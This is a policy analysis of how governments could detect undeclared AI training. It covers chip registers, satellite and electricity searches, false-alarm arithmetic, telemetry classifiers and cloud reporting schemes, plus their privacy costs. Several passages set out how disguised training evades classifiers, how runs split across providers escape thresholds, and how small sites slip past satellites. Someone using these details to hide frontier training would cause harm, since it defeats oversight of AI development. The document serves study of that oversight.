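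### China's official total

Chinese officials put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops, or 1.882 × 10^21 operations a second. That equals about 1.9 million H100s at their 16-bit speed, or 950,000 at their 8-bit speed, which is the speed used to calculate H100-equivalents.

Outside estimates are mostly higher than the 8-bit reading. Epoch's figures for official and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million, but that includes Western cloud services that Chinese companies rent. As a check, another ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million. This is only weak evidence for the first figure, because the analyst already knew that figure and admitted to a lot of guesswork.

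The official total does little to help investigators find hidden training, because without a list of owners they have nothing to subtract from it.

### What customs and bank records can add

Two countries often record the same trade, and a gap between their figures can reveal smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as differences in how countries classify servers and treat goods in transit.

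Customs records can miss chips that are declared as something else. In June 2026 Malaysian officers found AI chips worth about $13 million in 72 servers declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Searching shipment by shipment also finds very little of the total diverted. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, about 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case. Its records are more useful for showing which routes and companies smugglers use.

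Bank records could be better for finding large purchases. At the same prices, 10,000 H100-equivalents cost about $177 million. Renting is expensive too. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost only $14 million, which is much easier to hide among ordinary cloud bills. Bank records show who paid whom but not necessarily what for, and a buyer can split the payments among shell companies. Only two of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include financial intelligence.

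### Chip registers and location checks

Seven of those eight proposals include a register listing each chip's serial number, owner and address. Owners would have to report every sale or move. Governments could start registering chips at the factory, because TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips and only three companies make the memory those chips need. Chips sold before the register began would be missing unless their owners declared them. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, those older chips will make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two, but there will still be tens of millions of them.

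A location check would test whether a chip is where the register says. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. It can't be in China, because even Hainan, the southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. Smugglers could disconnect a chip, but inspectors would then have a reason to visit its registered address. The check fails if someone can extract the chip's key and use it to answer from another machine. It also reveals only where a chip is, so a developer could still train a secret model at the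 registered address.

### US legislation

No US law requires location checks yet, but one may soon. In early December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one. The bills gained support in November after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

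Reports conflict on whether the Chip Security Act would require location verification on exported chips. The version introduced in 2025 directed the Commerce Department to require it within 180 days, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not force companies to add location tracking and accepted some of their existing security practices. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a congressional committee's press release saying the bill does require location verification. The text of the defence bill should settle the question.

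The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but not the House, would encourage whistleblowers by giving them 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for some overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. Officials could learn from licence applications about some of the rented chips that ownership data miss.

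All of these measures are meant to keep chips or computing power from China, so they would reveal little about secret training in the United States. The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have required location checks only on chips that were exported or already abroad. Epoch estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

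## Can an undeclared data centre be found?

An undeclared data centre is one whose operator hasn't told the government that it contains AI chips. It may be in plain view, or the operator may have tried to hide it. Investigators can search for both kinds with satellite images, electricity records, human sources and intercepted communications. How well these methods work depends mostly on the size of the site.

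### What a large site reveals

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Nearly all of that turns into heat, so the operator needs powerful cooling equipment, usually outside the building. Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the power grid. Warehouses and factories may have one of these but rarely have all three. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

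A data centre also draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night.

Large projects also leave records. In the United States, operators normally need an air quality permit because backup generators burn diesel. The permit lists the generators and their capacity, and the application sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. Builders mention big projects in their publicity, and grid operators announce large new customers. Hundreds of construction workers, technicians and suppliers may know about a big site, and any of them could reveal it.

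### Satellite images

Governments can photograph another country from orbit without its consent. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what countries report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). Aircraft and drones take more detailed pictures, but a country can bar them from its airspace.

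Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million, and the pictures would soon be out of date. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show newly cleared land and large buildings, but their ten-metre pixels are too coarse to show cooling fans.

Researchers therefore usually start with a tip. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and knew some were in Madison County. Its researchers looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land, found several large buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

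Once they have found a site, they can estimate its size from its cooling equipment:

power used by computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same capacity. But Epoch first put one Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power.

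The Federation of American Scientists studied two sites whose locations were already public. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was nearing completion only in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the cooling equipment implied a capacity of 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

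These cases show that satellite images can expose a false construction claim and roughly indicate a site's size. They don't show whether anyone could have found the sites without help, and the study concludes that images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Its author also worked on Epoch's data centre project, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch's methods. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a data centre. Epoch still has to infer the chip type at most sites from what the owner is known to have bought.

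Heat-sensing satellites can help show whether a site is running. In December 2025, the British company SatVu published a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). The method's main weakness is that investigators can't distinguish AI chips from bitcoin machines using a thermal image alone, because both give off a lot of heat. The Rockdale site, for example, belongs to a bitcoin mining company.

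### How small a site can satellites find?

The best evidence on how size affects detection comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the program found, so it's unclear how much its perfect score shows. At 95% confidence, finding ten out of ten would mean a true detection rate of at least 74%, while finding 100 out of 100 would mean at least 97%. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres.

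The result for small sites is just as uncertain. After four misses in a row, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 50%. Since none of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program might also work somewhat below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

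Some large sites may also be harder to recognise than the perfect score suggests. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

Epoch's public data centre hub shows what a small team can find by combining images, permits and news. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the hub's sites held about 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents known at the end of 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the hub covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

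Neither figure is a detection rate, because Epoch deliberately leaves out many sites and concentrates on large American data centres that opened in 2024 or later. The hub's 96 sites can supply 15.1 GW to their computers, or 157 MW each on average, so they are weak evidence of how easy a 10 MW site is to find. Epoch warns that many sites below 100 MW may be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that together they could hold a significant share of AI chips.

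*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of more than 500 systems covers only 10 to 20% of those that exist. Epoch has fewer sites for China, but Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) includes a map of AI data centres there. Officials could use such lists to exclude known sites from a search.

### Why smaller sites look ordinary

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it needs as much cooling equipment as a much larger building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious.

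A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also stand beside hospitals and hotels. About 3% of the millions of commercial buildings in the US have central chillers, so tens of thousands could look similar to the data centre. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time for a run of 10^25 FLOP |
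|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | Nearly 8 years |

The training times assume 40% utilisation at 16-bit precision. On those assumptions, a site too small for satellites to identify could train a model above the EU's threshold in less than a year.

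Satellites can reliably find only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but some proposed international agreements would require officials to find much smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten list a proposal by Anthony Aguirre that would require licences above 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s. One by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would set its threshold at a tenth of that. A third, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s.

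### Electricity records

An investigator with a utility's records can look for customers whose demand is large and steady, and can estimate the most training a site could have done. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 69 million H100-hours, which would use about 69 gigawatt-hours at roughly one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. A site that used only 20 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have completed the run on H100s, though it might have done so on more efficient chips.

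Many other customers use electricity day and night, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories. US officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and warned that this was probably an undercount. They also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres used more than 0.1 MW. A data centre using about 0.1 MW has a similar demand to a medium-sized shop or office with refrigeration or equipment that runs all night, and there are millions of those.

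Sources disagree about whether this method needs the country's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten say it requires the utility's cooperation, which an unfriendly country could refuse. Wasil and colleagues say a government can use it alone, because spies could obtain the data. Even without records for individual customers, analysts might notice that a region uses more power than its known industries need. Economists have used a similar comparison to question China's reported growth.

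### Human sources and intercepted communications

An insider can reveal things that images don't show, such as what the chips are for. Large projects are easier to discover this way because more people know about them. Nobody has measured how often people report secret AI projects, but suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, and each decides independently. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports the project is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. In reality, the decisions would not be independent, because a government running a secret project would choose loyal staff, and one arrest might frighten everyone else.

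Investigators can also track the equipment. According to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025), US authorities hid location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to see whether the chips were diverted to China. A tracker can lead investigators to a building, but only if they already suspect the shipment.

Intercepting communications doesn't require the target country's consent either, but investigators probably can't recognise training from internet traffic alone. The chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, nearly all of it over the site's own network. The site's internet traffic, such as downloads of training data, is modest and irregular. Messages between managers, builders and suppliers are probably more useful, though there is no public measurement of how often intercepting them reveals an undeclared data centre.

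Ground sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals from a data centre's equipment. They have to be near the site, so investigators use them to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for unknown sites.

| Method | What investigators need | Possible without the target country's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A list of places to check | Yes |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to airspace | Only covertly |
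| Electricity records | Data from the utility | Only through spying |
| Whistleblowers and agents | Someone who knows and is willing to talk | Yes |
| Formal interviews with staff | Access to the staff | No |
| Intercepted communications | Access to calls, messages or networks | Yes |
| Ground sensors | Equipment near a suspected site | Only covertly |

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose officials want to check 20,000 candidate sites, the middle of Pilz and Heim's range for data centres above 0.1 MW. Five of them are undeclared AI data centres. The officials have a method that detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

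real alarms = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

false alarms = 19,995 × 0.01 = 200

share of alarms that are real = 4.5 / 204.5 = 2.2%

About 98% of the alarms would be false, so no government could reasonably accuse another based on one alarm. The search would still be useful because it would cut the list from 20,000 sites to about 200, few enough for analysts to examine individually.

A second method helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If officials checked every alarm against electricity records, with the same two error rates, about four real sites and two false alarms would remain, so about 67% of those left would be real. Bitcoin mines could make the second check less useful because they can resemble AI data centres in both images and electricity records. If 50 of the 200 false alarms were bitcoin mines and all of them passed the second check, only about 7% of the remaining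 alarms would be real.

| Search | Real sites flagged | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 candidates, one method | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| 20,000 candidates, two methods with unrelated errors | 4.1 | 2 | 67% |
| 20,000 candidates, two methods both fooled by 50 bitcoin mines | 4.1 | 52 | 7% |
| 1,000 candidates above 10 MW, one method | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

Searches for large sites are much easier because the same method produces far fewer false alarms when there are fewer candidates, as the last row shows. The first three rows are also optimistic, because a 90% detection rate is unrealistic for sites of 0.1 or 1 MW.

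### What an empty search rules out

If officials check every alarm and find no undeclared data centre, the result could mean that there are none or that the search missed them. Which is more likely depends on the detection rate and on what the officials believed beforehand. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that one hidden site existed. After an empty search with a 90% detection rate, that chance falls to

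(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

With a 30% detection rate, it falls only to 15%.

Officials can also ask how many sites the search could have missed. If each site has the same chance p of being found, independently of the others, the chance of missing all n sites is (1 − p)^n.

| Hidden sites | Chance of missing all at 90% detection | Chance of missing all at 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
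| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 1% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |
| 8 | Practically zero | 6% |
| 9 | Practically zero | 4% |

If a search has a 90% chance of detecting each hidden site, finding nothing rules out two or more sites at the usual 5% cut-off. If the chance is 30%, finding nothing rules out only nine or more. Eight undetected sites with 10,000 H100s each could together complete about ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, so even a worldwide search that found nothing could leave room for several powerful models.

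The table assumes that missing one site doesn't make the search more likely to miss the next. If the same government conceals all its sites in the same way, a method that fails on one will probably fail on the others. At a 30% detection rate, the chance of missing five such sites could be much closer to 70% than to 17%.

### Could a large project stay hidden?

Deliberate concealment lowers the detection rate, but nobody has publicly measured by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide. They say investigators could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000, though they stress that this range is very uncertain. A site at the upper end of the range could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

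In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2024) recommend concentrating on chips and their supply chain more than on looking for buildings, partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect. They also expect developers to become better at training one model across several data centres, which would make the size of any single building less informative. With this approach, officials would still have to find the chips sold before tracking began.

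*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each of which could provide separate evidence that a country is following an agreement. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement.

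Inspectors can't attach devices to chips they don't know about, so the three layers that rely on people probably matter most for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart, however, consider whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective. No AI agreement has put these methods into practice, so there are no results from one to support either view.

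Public research may also underestimate what intelligence agencies can do. When researchers found new Chinese missile sites in commercial satellite images, the US military had probably long known about them, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*. The military may have kept quiet to protect its sources. Agencies could likewise know about data centres that are missing from Epoch's hub.

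In 2026, IFP recommended that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without another country's cooperation, and that they collect and analyse more information about foreign AI development. It doesn't assume that the agencies' current abilities are enough. To judge whether finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there, the agencies would also need to test these methods on data centres whose locations they know but the searchers don't. The tests should include sites below 10 MW, for which the only public evidence is four misses.

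## Can training be detected inside a known data centre?

Officials who have found a data centre still don't know whether anyone is training a model in it. The same chips can be used to train a model, run one that answers users' questions, or simulate the weather. The company that runs the site can often tell how the chips are being used from their power use, memory and traffic, without reading its customers' data.

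### What training looks like from outside

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and answering a question takes about two, so training needs about three times as much computation and energy for the same amount of text. A chip processes text more slowly in training, so it doesn't draw three times the power. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which training used more power than serving users.

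Training also uses more memory than running a model. It typically takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 160 gigabytes for training, compared with 20 to run it at 16-bit precision.

Traffic between chips differs most between training and serving users when the training run is large. In training, groups of chips work on different examples and normally combine their corrections to the weights after every step. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, estimate that the data exchanged each time is roughly the size of the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Chips serving users also exchange data, but they have no corrections to combine. They also send a stream of answers to the internet, while a training run normally sends almost nothing out.

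Cloud companies already record how customers use their hardware, so that they can bill them and maintain equipment. According to Seferis and Fist, they know which hardware a customer reserved and for how long, how much energy it used, and how much data moved between machines. Some also record how busy each chip is. The companies don't collect the customer's code or training data. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, though they are technically able to.

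### The June 2026 telemetry study

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a chip's automatic readings, called telemetry, are enough to recognise training. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a powerful data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that the researchers had disguised. Another 352 used finished AI models, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

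The researchers recorded nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory in use. Their classifier, a program that takes a vote among 400 decision trees, judged 30 seconds of readings at a time. It was right 98.2% of the time across all workloads. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

| Test | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
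| All workloads | 98.2% |
| Disguises the classifier had never seen, average | 95.2% |
| Unseen disguises on several chips at once | At least 99.6% |
| Unseen disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings | 43 to 87% |

The 43 to 87% detection rate in the last row applies only to disguised training by an unusually well-informed opponent. The average in the second row excludes these attacks. After the researchers added examples of the hardest disguises to the classifier's training data, it recognised those disguises every time. The researchers have released their classifier for others to test, so a cloud company would still have reason to train its own version and keep it secret.

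The classifier also worked on chip models that were missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine chip models in turn, and accuracy on the omitted one was always above 99% for undisguised work. But all nine were Nvidia's, so the study didn't test Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The largest test used eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because they produce more traffic, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

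### A million jobs a month

Suppose a cloud company runs a million jobs a month and 1% of them are training. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%.

| Training jobs in the million | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 989 | 11 | 30,569 | 3% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,890 | 110 | 30,294 | 25% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 98,900 | 1,100 | 27,540 | 78% |

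If only 1% of runs were training, three of every four alarms would be false. In the study, 97% of alarms were correct, mainly because 62% of the runs were training. If 100 of the 10,000 training jobs were disguised like those in the hardest test, the classifier would detect between 43 and 87 of them.

This calculation treats the error rates as rates per job, but the study measured them on 30-second stretches, and a day-long job contains 2,880 of those. If one suspicious stretch were enough for an alarm, the company would flag nearly every long job. Requiring most stretches to look like training would remove many of these false alarms, except when a non-training job resembles training throughout.

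A company could also ignore small jobs. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models, takes about 694,000 H100-hours, or 29 days on 1,000 chips. Suppose 500 of the million jobs are that large and 100 of those are training. At the study's error rates, the classifier would find about 99 of the 100 and raise 12 false alarms, so staff could contact all 111 customers.

The company may not see separate jobs. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing capacity in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years. A customer could train several models during a contract that long and serve users in between. To count the training runs, the company would have to work out from the readings when each one began and ended.

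### Combining reports from several cloud companies

One company's records can't show what a customer is doing at another. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require cloud companies to identify their AI customers, an idea Microsoft had already proposed. In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies should also keep records and help governments check whether developers follow the rules. Seferis and Fist turn these ideas into a procedure:

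1. **Identity check.** The cloud company verifies who a large customer is. It already holds names, billing addresses and payment details.
2. **Classification.** The customer declares what each large job is for. The company also checks the job's total compute, its speed and the traffic between machines against three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training.
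3. **Report.** The company reports large jobs to a central body, which could receive a code for each customer instead of a name.
4. **Comparison.** The central body adds up the customer's jobs across all the companies and picks out cases for inspection.

For the second step, Seferis and Fist suggest a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the former US reporting threshold of 10^26, so that the central body also learns about the parts of a larger run. Suppose a developer does 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training at each of three cloud companies, perhaps because none had enough free chips. Each job is below 10^26 FLOP, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26. The total doesn't show whether the developer trained one model or three. Large exchanges of data between jobs running at the same time would suggest a single model. For jobs that ran one after another, an inspector would have to find out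 whether each job continued training the model from the previous one.

The procedure also flags customers whose combined jobs run fast enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. A run of 10^26 FLOP in three years requires about 10^18 operations a second, or 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. A company that only serves a popular model could easily use that many. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few companies to be able to pay for frontier training.

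Seferis and Fist base their paper on reasoning and do not test the comparison on real cloud records. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training. This is plausible for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but 1,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^25 FLOP within a year, and dozens of smaller cloud companies own AI chips. The comparison also depends on the identity checks to show the central body which accounts belong to the same customer. Companies in the United States, Europe and China would have to report to the same body or to governments that share their records, which Seferis and Fist consider the main obstacle.

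Baker and colleagues point out that training spread over many smaller sites is harder to detect. A short fine-tuning run that removes an open-weight model's safeguards would fall below all the thresholds, so the scheme would help count large training runs but not most derivatives.

### US proposals for cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but had not finalised the rule by March 2025, according to the copy used for AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). CNAS's *Closing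 the Remote Access Loop* (June 2026) still described a lack of oversight of cloud activity relevant to national security.

Congress has considered a different approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to renting chips over the internet. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. If the bill became law, the department would still have to write any rules requiring identity checks or training reports, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains.

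The department's own licensing rule took effect on 19 November, before the Senate had acted. Its export-control bureau said the rule aimed to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

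National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the rule, exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' identities, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

But the licence requirement depends mainly on who the customer is. Apart from an exception for systems that recommend products or posts, it treats training models and serving users alike. Officials reading a licence application for 5,000 chips would not learn how many models the customer trains on them. A customer with 750 H100s, which is below the limit, could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months without a licence.

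The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The new licence requirement also probably doesn't cover Chinese customers who rent chips in American data centres, since sales to US companies operating at home are not exports, as Tan explained in May.

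### Owners who train their own models

Cloud reporting works because the cloud company is separate from the developer. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, where there is no customer to identify and no outside company to file a report. A count based only on cloud reports would therefore miss developers that own their chips.

A government could require owners to report their training, as Executive Order 14110 once did. Checking these reports would be harder, because an owner controls both the chips and the equipment that measures them. Rahman and Tajdari say monitoring would require readings that the owner's software can't alter, a digital signature on the data, and proof that nobody has changed the monitoring program. They leave the design of hardware that provides these protections as an open problem.

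Until it exists, officials can compare an owner's declarations with other evidence. For example, Baker and colleagues write that a major AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials can use power figures to estimate the most training a site could have done, whoever owns it, but not to tell whether its chips were training a model or serving users.

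## What do these methods cost in privacy and secrecy?

Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use would expose companies' commercial plans but reveal almost nothing about private individuals. Officials learn little about large companies from an internet scan for model servers, but the scan records hobbyists' home connections.

These methods could expose three kinds of secrets. The first is personal information, such as where people live or what they ask a model. The second is trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't have them, such as a model's architecture. The third is state secrets, including where a country keeps its military computers and how its intelligence agencies learned about a rival's.

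### Whom each method affects

| Method | What officials collect | Uninvolved people or firms affected | Personal privacy | Trade secrets | State secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public databases, model-sharing sites | What developers chose to post | Few | Low | Low | Low |
| Internet scans | Addresses, model names, exposed instructions | Most owners of the servers found | Medium | Low | Low |
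| Evaluators inside companies | Unreleased models, internal documents | Staff of a few companies | Low | High | Medium |
| Chip registers | Owner and address of each chip | Every buyer of AI chips | Low | Medium | High |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment | Everyone in the picture, in little detail | Low | Medium | High |
| Electricity records | Each customer's power use | Possibly every household | High | Medium | Medium |
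| Cloud reports | Large customers' identities and jobs | Mostly companies | Low | High | Medium |
| Intercepted communications | Calls and messages | Everyone in contact with the target | High | High | High |

These ratings are rough judgements, and they depend on how widely officials search. A utility that checked all its accounts for steady demand would process every household's meter readings, which can reveal when people are at home. If it checked only customers above 1 megawatt, the search would include almost no households.

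A full internet scan sends requests to billions of addresses, almost none of which have a model server. SentinelOne recorded about 870 other hosts for every one it found with instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

Satellite images hardly affect individuals, but they can expose a secret government site, and publishing them can reveal how good the observer's satellites are.

### US limits on customer records

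The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant before searching. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that this protection doesn't cover information people have given to a company, such as bank records. This is called the third-party doctrine.

The Court limited the doctrine in 2018, when it held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain days of a person's location records from a phone company. It went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had made Google search for phones near a Virginia credit union, and eventually received about two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The Court held six to three that this was also a search, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is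 a Search* (2026). One of the six, Justice Gorsuch, relied on Chatrie's ownership of the data rather than on privacy.

The ruling may protect much of what developers keep in the cloud. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* points out that the majority also described emails and documents on a company's servers as private. Model weights and training data could be treated the same way. Billing totals are less likely to be, because they reveal little about anyone's private life.

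Chatrie is also relevant because the police started with a place instead of a suspect. Officials would also be starting without a suspect if they asked a cloud company for every customer that had used 69 million H100-hours, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The Court left open whether the warrant in Chatrie was valid. State courts disagree about similar requests for everyone who searched the internet for certain words. Colorado's highest court required a warrant and Pennsylvania's did not, according to Paul, Weiss.

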